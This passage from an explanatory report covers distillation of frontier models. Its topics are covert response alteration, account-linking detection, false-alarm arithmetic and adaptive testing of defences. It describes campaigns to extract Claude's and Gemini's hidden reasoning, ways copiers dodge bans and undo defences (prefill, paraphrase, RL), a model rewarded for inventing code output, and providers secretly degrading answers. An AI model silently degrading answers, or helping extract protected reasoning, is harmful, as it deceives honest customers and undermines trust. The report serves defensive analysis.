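If altered answers also harm honest customers, a provider can send them only to accounts it suspects of distillation. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommended this in their advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. According to MeriTalk, the agencies advised American AI companies to subtly alter their responses when they suspect malicious distillation, to make the outputs less valuable.

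Companies already make some covert changes. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which showed that the API silently added fake tool definitions to the instructions in some sessions. A student model trained on those sessions might learn to use tools that don't exist.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay published the most detailed design for selective alteration in November 2026. If a separate detector flags a user, the API changes the style of the model's reasoning in one of four ways:

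- **Scratchpad:** informal thinking aloud.
- **Distractor:** a digression about an unrelated problem.
- **Dead end:** a wrong approach that the model then corrects.
- **Jargon:** dense technical language.

To prepare a style, the provider collects the model's internal activations on 200 ordinary answers and 200 answers in that style. The difference between the two averages is a steering vector, a direction inside the model that corresponds to the style. While the model writes for a flagged user, the API adds this vector to the activations x at a chosen layer:

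x̃ = x + α × ‖x‖ × v

Here v is the steering vector scaled to length 1, ‖x‖ is the size of the original activations, and α sets the strength. Steering takes very little extra computation. The API uses a secret key to pick a style for each request, so a copier who repeats a prompt may get a different style each time.

Three of the four students lost between 9% and a little over 11% of accuracy on GSM8K, while the teacher's accuracy changed little. The strongest student, Qwen3-8B, lost only 6% to 7% on GSM8K and MATH problems. One style, digressions, worked far better on its own, lowering the weakest Qwen student's accuracy on GSM8K by up to 32%. The effect was much smaller on multiple-choice questions.

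Whether a copier can undo the damage by rewording the traces depends on which model rewords them. With DIPPER, an older paraphrasing model that swaps words and reorders sentences, the students did about as badly as before. The false starts and digressions were still there in different words. When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was told to keep every fact and remove anything irrelevant, the defence stopped working. Three of the styles became easier to learn from than before, probably because they had made the teacher write more and the rewritten traces kept the extra detail.

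Rewriting the answers costs the copier little money. An open-weight model that can do it runs on modest hardware, and anyone who can afford millions of API requests can afford this too. The defence may still work against a copier who doesn't notice it.

The main attraction of the agencies' advice is that copiers may not notice altered answers right away. When a provider refuses requests or bans accounts, copiers know at once that they have been found, and they can open new accounts or switch to another model, as Anthropic says Zhipu did. If the API quietly returns worse answers instead, the copier keeps paying and may discover the problem only after training a model on them. A careful copier would notice sooner, by training a small student model on the first few thousand answers or comparing answers from different accounts.

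The provider also has to detect most of the copying. Ngo and Chattopadhyay altered only some of the training data to imitate an imperfect detector. Student models trained with half of the answers altered did about as well as those trained with none altered, and the damage became pronounced only at 75%. In a campaign of a million requests spread over thousands of accounts, the provider would need to flag about 750,000 requests. A provider that can detect that much of a campaign could also ban most of the accounts, so covert alteration is worthwhile only if unknowingly training on altered answers harms the copier more than a ban would.

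### The customer wrongly suspected

Ngo and Chattopadhyay didn't test how their defence affects honest customers flagged by mistake. Such mistakes are likely because honest customers can show the same signs as copiers. ExecutiveGov reports that the advisory tells companies to look for unusual accounts, heavy use relative to the subscription, and enterprise-scale numbers of requests. A start-up that opens an account on Friday and processes 100,000 legal documents by Monday fits all three.

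The mildest kind of alteration pads correct answers with false starts and digressions, so the start-up waits longer and pays for the extra tokens. If the provider instead inserts errors, the start-up may give a client a wrong summary or ship a program with a bug.

Customers who are wrongly flagged and secretly given worse answers will probably blame the model or their own prompts, and may leave. Unlike banned customers, they don't know they were flagged, so they can't appeal, and the provider never learns that its detector was wrong. Even a low false-alarm rate can therefore do damage that the provider's records don't show.

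Outside researchers are especially at risk of receiving altered answers, because they test a model by sending it thousands of varied prompts, many of them mathematics or code. If the provider mistakes them for copiers, they may publish results that don't reflect the model ordinary customers use. Anthropic responded to a similar objection to Fable's hidden limits by making them visible, but the agencies' advice only works if the change stays hidden.

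A provider that follows the advice anyway can limit the harm. It can change only style and reasoning, leaving facts, code and final answers intact. It can also refund the extra tokens and have a person review each flagged account within a few days, then clear or ban it. These limits would weaken the defence, since correct answers are useful for training a copy even in an odd style. However, an honest customer flagged by mistake would lose some time but would not get wrong results.

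## Watching accounts and traffic

Before a provider can ban copiers or send them worse answers, it has to find their requests among everyone else's. It can't identify a copier from a single request for a proof, but it may be able to from ten thousand if it can work out which requests come from the same copier.

### What the provider looks for

Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. The prompt looks harmless on its own, but becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

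Repeated wording alone is weak evidence of distillation, because most software sends the same opening instructions with every request. A travel company's chatbot, for example, may send the same paragraph a million times a week. Similar wording from accounts that appear unrelated is stronger evidence. To find it, a provider can split each prompt into overlapping three-word sequences and calculate what fraction of the different sequences in two prompts appear in both. If each prompt has 20 different sequences and they share 16, the two prompts contain 24 different sequences in total, so the overlap is 16/24, or 67%. But a copier can have a model reword every prompt, so the provider also needs signals that don't depend on wording.

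| Signal | A copying campaign | An honest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Many accounts use one template | They all use the same popular coding tool |
| Topics | Nearly every request tests one skill | The customer sells a single product |
| Payment | Many accounts share a card | An agency pays for its clients |
| Timing | Accounts start and stop together | A class is doing an exercise |
| New models | Traffic moves to a new model within a day | The developer always wants the best model |

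The combination of signals matters more than any single one. Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts had identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It took this as a sign that DeepSeek was spreading the work across accounts to get more answers and avoid detection. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

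A search for repetition can miss the start of a campaign. Anthropic describes one laboratory that sent more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to make Claude reveal its hidden reasoning. Most failed, and the laboratory then built a larger campaign on the few that worked. A provider could still have noticed thousands of blocked attempts from connected accounts.

Providers find such connections by following links. If account A shares a card with account B, and B uses the same unusual prompt as account C, the provider can investigate all three together, even though A and C have nothing in common. A long chain can also implicate honest people, especially if one of the accounts belongs to a proxy reseller with thousands of customers.

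Linking accounts doesn't reveal who controls them. To identify the operators, Anthropic used network addresses, technical data attached to requests and, in some cases, evidence from other companies that had seen the same copiers. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. Anthropic says it is highly confident in these attributions, but outsiders can't check them because it hasn't published the underlying records.

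### The campaigns that Anthropic alleges

Anthropic counts exchanges, each a request and its answer. The table combines the figures it published in February and September 2026, nearly all of which are minimums. Each daily average is the total divided by the length of the period. For Alibaba and Moonshot, this assumes activity throughout the three months.

| Published | Company accused | Exchanges | Period | Average per day |
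|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | 150,000 | Not given | Unknown |
| February | Moonshot | 3.4 million | Not given | Unknown |
| February | MiniMax | 13 million | Not given | Unknown |
| September | Alibaba | 151 million | May to July 2026 | 1.6 million |
| September | Moonshot | 23 million | May to July 2026 | 250,000 |
| September | DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | 860,000 |
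| September | Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 200,000 |
| September | Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 20,000 |

The totals are hard to compare because they cover periods of very different lengths. Alibaba's total is more than twelve times DeepSeek's, but its daily average is only about twice as high. An exchange is also not the same as a training example. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot's total may include answers that it passed to its own customers and never saved.

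The three companies accused in February used about 24,000 accounts in total. The September figures show that a single account may need to send very few requests. In one ten-day operation, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. One developer with a coding agent can easily send more than that in an afternoon. Xiaomi's 1,500 accounts averaged about 13 requests a day each. Alibaba's campaign, at its peak, sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. A limit of 100 requests per account per day would therefore have interfered with Alibaba's campaign but hardly affected Moonshot's.

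OpenAI made similar accusations in a memo to a US House committee in February. Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI had detected "new, obfuscated methods" for getting around its defences. According to The News, the memo alleged that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had accessed OpenAI's models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. The methods OpenAI described are similar to those Anthropic described, and an analysis on Just Security, a US website on law and national security, treats the memo as corroborating Anthropic's account. However, both companies compete with DeepSeek and rely on records that only they can see.

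Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini show its full reasoning in the user's own language. The range of questions suggested an attempt to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning.

In its account of distillation, Google's report names no company and attributes the attempts to businesses and researchers around the world. A provider that looked only for Chinese laboratories would probably miss some of these attempts. Mahmood (2026) nevertheless cited the report in testimony to the same House committee, after stating that all major US AI companies, including Google, had accused Chinese companies of distillation.

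Few of the accused have answered the specific allegations. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September accusations, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The News reported that DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to questions about OpenAI's memo. DeepSeek's earlier denial concerns the training of R1, which took place well before the campaigns in the table. Tian Feng, formerly of SenseTime, defended distillation in June without disputing any of the numbers, before Anthropic accused SenseTime too.

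### Why bans alone fail

Anthropic says Alibaba began with nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, which used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and home internet connections to look like ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts it had ready. Some of those accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a provider can't assume that everything sent through one account comes from the same company.

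Resellers also recover quickly from bans. In a case that involved biology research, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that resold access to Claude, and it worked with partners to shut down the platform's relay networks. The operator returned within days and was soon using subscriptions under new identities.

Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a network before it bans the accounts, so that it can act against the whole network at once. But the copier keeps collecting answers during the investigation. At Alibaba's peak rate, a copier would collect about 21 million exchanges in one more week, more than all three February campaigns together. The provider could block the clearest copying requests in the meantime, but this would warn the copier.

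How quickly a provider bans accounts greatly affects the cost of copying. Suppose a copier pays $10 for a new account and uses it to send 860 requests a day. Each answer has 4,000 tokens and costs $0.10 at $25 per million tokens.

| Time until the ban | Answers collected | Account cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 25,800 | $0.0004 |
| 1 day | 860 | $0.012 |
| 2 hours | 72 | $0.14 |

If an account lasts a month, its price adds little to the cost of each answer, but a ban within two hours more than doubles that cost. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation, some of them less than two hours after an attack began. Quick bans are probably easiest when a new account resembles a network that Anthropic has already investigated.

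A copier can respond by sending fewer requests from each account. At Moonshot's rate of fewer than six a day, a provider would usually see no more than one request from an account in two hours, which is too little to judge it by. But collecting a million answers a day at that rate would take nearly 180,000 accounts, which would cost about $1.8 million at $10 each.

### How often a flag is right

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the requests it flags, because copying makes up a small share of all traffic. If r is the share of requests that come from copiers, d is the share of those requests that the detector catches, and f is the share of honest requests that it flags by mistake, then

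share of flags that are right = r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

Suppose a provider handles a billion requests a day, and 3 million of them come from copiers. A detector that catches 90% flags 2.7 million of those requests. If it also flags 0.1% of the 997 million honest requests, that adds 997,000 false alarms.

| Copiers' requests per day | Correct flags | False alarms at 0.1% | Flags that are right | Flags that are right if false alarms fall to 0.01% |
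|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 2.7 million | 997,000 | 73% | 96% |
| 300,000 | 270,000 | 999,700 | 21% | 73% |

A detector's flags therefore become less reliable when a defence succeeds. If copying falls by nine tenths, the number of false alarms stays about the same, so the share of flags that are correct drops from 73% to 21%. A provider that banned every flagged account without further checks would then be banning mostly innocent accounts.

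More evidence can fix this. In the second row there are 0.27 correct flags for every false alarm. Suppose a flagged request comes from an account that shares a payment card with other suspicious accounts, and that such sharing is 50 times as common among flagged copiers as among flagged honest customers. The ratio rises to 13.5 to 1, so about 93% of these flags are correct. The actual factor has to be estimated from real customer data, and it could be much lower than 50 if many agencies pay for their clients with one card.

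Counting each account's flags over time also helps. With a false-flag rate of 0.1%, an honest account with 1,000 requests would get one false flag on average. A copier that hides 100 copying requests among 900 ordinary ones would get about 90 flags. If the provider investigated only accounts with ten or more flags, it would wrongly investigate about one honest account in nine million.

Real mistakes are much less random. A company whose product asks the model to fill in a "reasoning" field may have every request blocked, while another company has none blocked. Willison (2026), for example, quotes Anthropic's estimate that a different safeguard, the hidden limits on language-model development in Fable 5, would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would affect at least 30% of their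 requests. A provider should therefore measure false alarms per customer as well as per request.

### Anthropic's classifier and its charges

According to 许, Anthropic says its classifier for detecting reasoning extraction has a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. The classifier works in two stages. Typically in such a design, a fast check screens every request and a slower one examines those it flags. If the fast check wrongly flags 2% of honest requests and the slower one confirms 4% of those, the combined false-alarm rate is 0.08%.

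A false-alarm rate usually means the share of honest requests that a detector flags. Under that definition, a rate "below 0.1%" still allows almost a million mistakes a day in the example above. If the rate instead meant the share of flagged requests that were honest, the same 2.7 million correct flags would come with fewer than 3,000 mistakes. Comparing two providers' rates therefore requires knowing which definition each provider uses.

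The figure also covers only attempts to extract reasoning. It doesn't measure how often Anthropic wrongly links an account to a copying network, which is a harder judgement with a more serious penalty. A customer can reword a prompt that was blocked by mistake, but a start-up that loses its account may have to switch off its product.

许 reports that Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, but only where the safeguard's false-alarm rate is below the same 0.1% threshold. Anthropic accepts that honest work in biology and machine learning can still trigger these blocks.

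The charge is too small to have stopped the laboratory that tested 12,000 ways to extract reasoning. According to 许, Anthropic also lowers the usage limits of accounts that keep trying. That probably matters more, because it slows the search for a method that works.

Detection also costs the provider money, because copiers pay for their requests. Anthropic has said publicly that it gave up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens by turning copiers away. At list prices of $5 to $25 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $5 million to $25 million. 许 reports that Anthropic acknowledges this gives providers a reason to do nothing.

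### When the requests come from real users

All the content signals depend on the copier writing the prompts. Anthropic alleges that in the September cases, several companies used prompts from their own customers instead.

Moonshot's operation, as Anthropic describes it, worked like this:

1. A customer sent a request to Kimi, Moonshot's model.
2. Moonshot forwarded the request to Claude through a network of fraudulent accounts, most of which seemed to be in Singapore or Japan.
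3. The customer received Claude's answer and believed that Kimi had written it.
4. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them for training.

DeepSeek allegedly did much the same with selected customers who used coding tools such as Claude Code. Xiaomi instead saved users' conversations with its own MiMo models and later ran them through Claude to produce training data, without showing users Claude's answers. Most of this began just as a free trial of one MiMo model was ending, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi launched the trial to collect material. The timing fits, but companies also offer free trials to win customers, and Xiaomi may have used the conversations only because it already had them.

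These requests share no template apart from the standard instructions of the coding tools. They come from real customers, and their content and timing depend on what those customers are working on and when, so a detector that judges the prompts will see ordinary use. The provider has to rely on evidence about the accounts, such as payment, location and links to known proxy networks. A ban also does Moonshot less harm here, since it can go back to answering with Kimi and its customers may never notice.

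Anthropic says the relayed requests from Moonshot's customers included names, email addresses, company code and working passwords. One user had uploaded surveillance footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, and another was working with a Russian government database. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers that their requests went to another company.

Anthropic's account also shows how much a provider may learn while investigating. To write these descriptions, Anthropic had to examine material that people had sent to Moonshot and DeepSeek, and it then published some of the details. The relaying had already exposed these customers, but the investigation meant that more people read what they had sent.

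### Transcripts bought from resellers

A copier can avoid sending any requests by buying conversations that other people have had. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime trained on exchanges with Claude that it bought from data vendors. The vendors got them from proxy resellers and other intermediaries that had recorded their users' conversations.

Suppose a reseller has 50,000 users who each send 20 requests a day. After a month, its logs contain 30 million exchanges, all from people who wanted the answers. A company that buys the logs never opens an account with the provider, so the provider cannot ban it. Anthropic gives no count of SenseTime's exchanges. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, also considers bought conversations harder to stop than direct attacks.

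The provider can still look for the reseller, whose account can look too varied for an ordinary customer, rather than too uniform as a copier's own account often does. Anthropic found one reseller account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages within days. But a small consultancy could produce a similar mix of requests, and legitimate services also send many people's requests through one account.

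Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own reseller. The service allegedly belongs to a shell company with no obvious connection to MiniMax and sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax built it to collect conversations. The hidden ownership is suspicious, but the choice of models is weak evidence, since customers who can't buy American models directly would pay a reseller for them.

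Bought and relayed conversations also make it hard to judge how well Anthropic's defences work. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the company's new methods cut the data harvested by copiers by 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that copiers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. But Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so if some copiers switched to transcripts from resellers it hasn't found, the measured amount would fall even though the copying continued.

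A 99% drop in reasoning tokens doesn't mean that copiers learn 99% less. In Anthropic's test, a student model trained on full reasoning traces from Opus 4.8 reportedly scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one trained on summarised reasoning still scored 71.8%.

### Checking who customers are

Identity checks could make replacement accounts harder to get. Anthropic can require customers to prove their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from countries it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail. In February, it tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that copiers had most often used to open fraudulent accounts.

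Checking the identity of only suspicious account holders loses far fewer honest customers than checking everybody. Suppose a million people open accounts in a month, 5,000 of them copiers, and one in ten honest customers would rather leave than send a photograph of their passport. Suppose also that the provider's detector flags 90% of the copiers' accounts and 1% of the honest ones. Checking everybody would lose 99,500 honest customers, while checking only flagged accounts would lose about 995 and still cover 4,500 of the copiers.

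| Who has to prove their identity | Copiers' accounts checked | Honest customers checked | Honest customers who leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5,000 | 995,000 | 99,500 |
| Flagged accounts only | 4,500 | 9,950 | 995 |

The selective check still reaches 90% of the copiers' accounts and drives away a hundredth as many honest customers. But more than two thirds of the people it stops are honest, so banning them without the check would be hard to defend.

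Copiers can get around an identity check by paying other people to pass it or by using API keys stolen from companies that already have. Honest customers who submit documents risk having them stolen from the provider. Some customers have good reasons to stay anonymous, and others don't have the right papers. A provider can reduce these problems for customers by asking for documents only when someone wants a high request limit.

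Promises to delete data conflict more directly with detection. Some services keep no record of what customers send, which is valuable to hospitals and law firms but prevents the provider from later comparing one request with thousands of others. Anthropic says the reseller in the biology case used such a service to hide its users' requests. Anthropic now argues that safe access to the most sensitive biology skills requires some data retention as well as checks on users and their institutions. To detect distillation, a provider could delete the text and keep less data, such as payment details, request times and a coded fingerprint of each prompt's template. That would reveal repeated prompts and linked accounts, but it wouldn't help much with relayed conversations.

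### Sharing evidence between companies

A copier can split its traffic so that no single company sees much of it. Anthropic says proxy networks spread requests across its API and several cloud platforms. It also says it shares technical signs of distillation with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. If four companies each see 200 accounts that use the same set of payment cards, together they may recognise a network of 800.

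Companies can compare many of these details without sharing conversations. Each can use a hash function to turn a card number into a fixed code and check whether another company has the same code. An ordinary hash function isn't safe enough, because someone who obtained a list of these codes could compute the code for every possible card number and look for matches. The companies need to add a secret key to the calculation and keep it away from anyone who might steal the list.

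Sharing also spreads mistakes. If one provider wrongly flags a start-up and the others ban it automatically, the start-up loses access to every leading model on the same day, perhaps without learning which company made the error. A shared flag should therefore prompt each provider to check its own records before it acts. The provider that raised the flag should also share its reasons, and send a correction if it later clears the customer. Checking first slows the response to real copiers by hours or days, which matters because a large campaign can collect 3 million answers in a day.

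## Testing whether a defence works

Published figures for how well a defence works depend on what the provider or researcher assumed about the copier, so anyone relying on a figure needs to know those assumptions. In one test described earlier, antidistillation sampling cut a student model's score by 23 points, but the loss fell to 5 points when the copier gave more weight to the useful answers.

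Libon and colleagues point out that researchers in related fields have repeatedly made the same mistake of testing defences on attackers who didn't adapt to them. Adaptive attackers later broke defences meant to protect image classifiers from doctored pictures, artists from imitation and chatbots from jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's rules).

### What counts as breaking a defence

A defence has failed if a copier gets what it wanted at a price it is willing to pay. Making the student model worse at writing essays won't stop a copier who wants it to fix Python programs, so a provider has to test the student on the skill it is worried about losing to copiers.

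Libon and colleagues count requests separately from distinct prompts. In their experiments the copier had 5,231 school-level maths problems and up to 20,924 requests, so it could ask again whenever an answer was wrong. A copier with 20,924 problems and only 5,231 requests would have to choose which problems to ask about. The costs also differ, because repeating a prompt may cost a few cents while writing a good new one may take an expert. They don't count what the copier does on its own computers, since the provider can't limit it.

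A defence could pass a test on one company's API and fail on another's, because some APIs let the customer write the first words of the model's answer, a feature called prefill. When Libon and colleagues used prefill to supply a single ordinary word, the student's accuracy rose by about 5 points. With enough requests, the student recovered almost completely at every setting that left the teacher at least 70% accurate. Antidistillation sampling changes the model's choice most easily where several next tokens are about equally likely, but a fixed opening makes the model more certain of what follows. DeepSeek's API offers prefill, while Anthropic removed it from Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards.

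The copier's budget in a test should reflect the cost of its next-best alternative. If that alternative costs $500,000, the provider would learn little from a test that stops after $5,000 of requests because the benchmark has run out of problems.

### Reinforcement learning after distillation

Libon and colleagues tested their students straight after distillation, as earlier studies had done. Javaheri and colleagues argued in September 2026 that a serious copier would then train the student with RL, and they measured the effect of this extra training. The scores below are average percentages on three sets of maths problems, GSM8K, Minerva Math and MATH-500. The teacher was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, or a 1.5-billion-parameter one for the smallest student.

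| Student | Base model | Distillation only | RL only | Distillation, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Gemma-2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |

Distillation followed by RL gave the best result for all five students, though only narrowly for the Qwen models. RL did more to improve accuracy on a single attempt, while distillation did more to raise the chance that at least one of many attempts was right. A student that imitates a teacher gives some probability to every kind of solution the teacher writes, including kinds it can't yet carry out reliably. RL then makes the successful solutions more likely.

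Larger students received either distillation or RL, but not both, because the researchers lacked the computing power to run RL on models above 3 billion parameters. RL usually produced higher scores for these students too. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 84.7% after distillation and 79.3% after RL. That model tended to write Python code and then invent its output. RL reinforced the habit because the invented output was often correct, whereas the teacher's text contained no code to imitate.

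### Altered answers after RL

Javaheri and colleagues then tested antidistillation sampling, which makes the teacher favour tokens that should harm a student trained on them. At the three strengths they tried, it reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. They repeated the test at the two milder strengths with a Llama student, a different teacher and harder training problems.

| What the student learned from before RL | Qwen2.5-0.5B, before RL | Qwen2.5-0.5B, after RL | Llama-3.2-3B, after RL |
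|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 24.3 | 40.3 | 24.3 |
| Unaltered text | 38.0 | 40.6 | 27.9 |
| Text altered at a 10% cost to the teacher | 34.9 | 40.8 | 22.3 |
| Text altered at a 30% cost | 30.7 | 41.3 | 21.4 |
| Text altered at an 86% cost | 13.1 | 34.3 | Not tested |

With the Qwen student, only the strongest setting of the defence did damage that lasted through RL. At the 30% setting, the student was 7.3 points behind before RL and slightly ahead afterwards. The strongest setting also cut the defended model's performance by 86%, and no company could sell a model with that large a loss. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would probably be too much.

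The comparison with no teacher weakens this result. After RL, the student trained on unaltered text scored just 0.3 points more than one that had never had a teacher, so there was almost no benefit for the defence to remove. Minerva Math is a slightly better test because training on unaltered text added 2.5 points there after RL. The students at the 10% and 30% settings kept nearly all of that gain.

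The Llama result favours the defence. Training on unaltered text added 3.6 points to the student's score after RL, but students trained on altered text scored lower than the student without a teacher. A copier using that student would have done better to ignore the API. The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the no-teacher score is identical to the one in the first experiment, which used easier training problems. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the students may simply have had a worse teacher, but accept that the defence can work in some cases.

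RL therefore doesn't always undo the damage, despite the paper's title, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. A copier could also combine methods that the two groups tried separately. Libon and colleagues deleted repeated passages from the altered text but didn't apply RL. Javaheri and colleagues applied RL after training on the text as the teacher wrote it.

### Summaries after RL

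The third experiment compared students trained on full reasoning traces with students trained on traces rebuilt from summaries. Javaheri and colleagues began with an open model as the teacher, so that they had the real traces, and used Llama-3.2-3B as the student.

| Training | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL only | 40.7 | 17.3 | 14.8 |
| Full traces, then RL | 48.7 | 23.6 | 19.4 |
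| Rebuilt traces, then RL | 36.7 | 22.5 | 21.0 |
| Full traces, then RL, after a second round | 48.4 | 26.1 | 22.4 |
| Rebuilt traces, then RL, after a second round | 49.0 | 23.5 | 20.6 |

After the first round, rebuilt traces were about as useful as full ones on the two harder sets. On the easier GSM8K, the student with rebuilt traces scored 12 points lower than the one with full traces, and also lower than the student without a teacher. A second round of distillation and RL removed that loss, but left the student with rebuilt traces about 2 points behind on the harder problems. Summaries may therefore still hold back a copier who trains for longer.

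The researchers also checked that the benefit came from the summaries. When the model that rebuilt the traces had to solve the problems without the summaries, its text gave the student no advantage after RL. Training directly on the summaries didn't help after RL either. A provider that tests only the raw summaries could therefore wrongly conclude that they are safe to publish.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini gave similar results. After RL, students trained on rebuilt traces roughly matched students trained on the full hidden traces. The researchers had extracted the hidden traces for comparison and reported the extraction to the companies. The student trained on the full Claude traces scored 22.8% on Minerva Math and 18.6% on MATH-500. The experiment also used Gemini Flash 3.6 summaries, but Google had already blocked the extraction method, so there were no full traces for comparison.

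These were easy conditions for rebuilding a trace. Half of Claude's traces had 175 tokens or fewer, so a summary could keep most of the steps, while DeepSeek-R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning on competition problems. All the tests were in mathematics, and Qwen2.5 students performed the same after RL whether they had learned from full traces, rebuilt traces or no teacher at all. These experiments don't show how much a summary of two hours of programming would help a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

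Anthropic's programming test, in which a student scored 80.4% with full traces and 71.8% with summaries, is closer to that case. The share of the full-trace gain that summaries preserved depends on the student's score without either. If that score was 60%, the summaries preserved 58% of the gain, but if it was 70%, they preserved only 17%. RL could then widen or close the gap between the two scores.

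### What Anthropic's 90 to 99% measures

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that, on early evidence, its defences had cut the data harvested by copiers by 90 to 99%, but accounts differ on what was measured. The description attached to the announcement refers to the "rate of distillation", while Reuters quotes Anthropic as counting "reasoning tokens extracted by distillers". *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a drop in "suspected" extraction.

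The count of reasoning tokens is the narrowest of these measures, and it can fall much further than the total amount of text. Suppose a copier sends a million requests, and each one produces 1,000 tokens of hidden reasoning and 200 tokens of visible text. If a defence stops 99% of the reasoning from leaking, the copier still gets 10 million reasoning tokens and all 200 million visible ones, so the total falls by only 82.5%, from 1.2 billion tokens to 210 million.

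The figure does have one advantage over the experiments above, because it comes from real copiers attacking a product on sale. A fall of this size probably means that some of the copiers' methods stopped working.

A percentage reduction doesn't show whether the remaining data is enough for a successful attack. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba over three months. A 99% cut would leave about 1.5 million. If a complete transcript of a long task takes 50 exchanges, that is still about 30,000 transcripts, roughly three times the minimum in Anthropic's definition of a successful attack.

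Copiers also start and stop campaigns for reasons unrelated to defences. Alibaba accounted for about 80% of all the exchanges in Anthropic's September list. If Alibaba had collected enough data and stopped, the total would have fallen by about that much without any new defence. The number of reasoning tokens extracted per attempt would be a better measure, because fewer attempts alone wouldn't lower it.

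The figure leaves out campaigns that Anthropic hasn't recognised, and it comes from a time when copiers had had little chance to adapt. The company's check for edited conversations was only six weeks old at the announcement. Copiers will probably keep looking for ways round it, and 许 reports Anthropic's warning that they can also switch to less protected models. Answers collected from another company's model would still help the student model but wouldn't appear in Anthropic's count.

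The figure also cannot show how well restricted access would hold up against a copier who targeted an approved customer's account, because Anthropic says it has not yet seen anyone try to distil Mythos 5.

### A test plan

A provider can get a more useful answer by playing the copier itself, in six steps:

1. Describe the copier: the skill it wants, its money, its requests and prompts, and exactly what the API accepts and returns. Assume it knows how the defence works.
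2. Train a student on answers from the undefended API.
3. Train one student without a teacher and another on answers from the best open-weight model.
4. Train two students on defended answers. One team uses the answers as they come, and another, which did not design the defence, tries to get round it.
5. Put every student through the same RL, and test it before and after.
6. Measure what the defence costs honest customers on their own tasks.

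The provider should decide in advance what result would justify the defence. It also has to choose a student model that clearly benefits from the undefended API after RL. The Qwen student in the antidistillation experiment would be a poor choice because it gained only 0.3 points.

This example uses invented numbers to show possible results for a company that sells a coding model. A copier with 20,000 programming problems makes 40,000 requests at $0.50 each, spending $20,000.

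| Student's source of answers | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 30% | 50% |
| Best open-weight model | 45% | 58% |
| Undefended API | 52% | 64% |
| Defended API, answers used as they come | 36% | 57% |
| Defended API, adaptive attacker | 44% | 61% |

The share of the copier's gain that the defence removes is

(S_undefended − S_defended) / (S_undefended − S_baseline)

where each S is a student's score. Before RL, against a copier who uses the answers as they come, the defence removes (52 − 36) / (52 − 30), or 73% of the gain over having no teacher. After RL, against an adaptive attacker, it removes (64 − 61) / (64 − 50), or 21%. A company that published the 73% would be reporting a real measurement of an unrealistic copier.

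The third comparison, with the free open-weight model, shows that the API is worth 6 points more to the copier without the defence and 3 points more with it. The defence therefore halves the advantage of copying this company. Whether that matters depends on how much the copier would pay for 3 points.

A 3-point difference can easily be due to chance. If the coding test has 1,000 problems, the standard error of the difference between two students is about 2.2 points, assuming their results are independent. With 5,000 problems, it falls to about 1 point. RL also gives slightly different results each run, so the provider should train each student several times.

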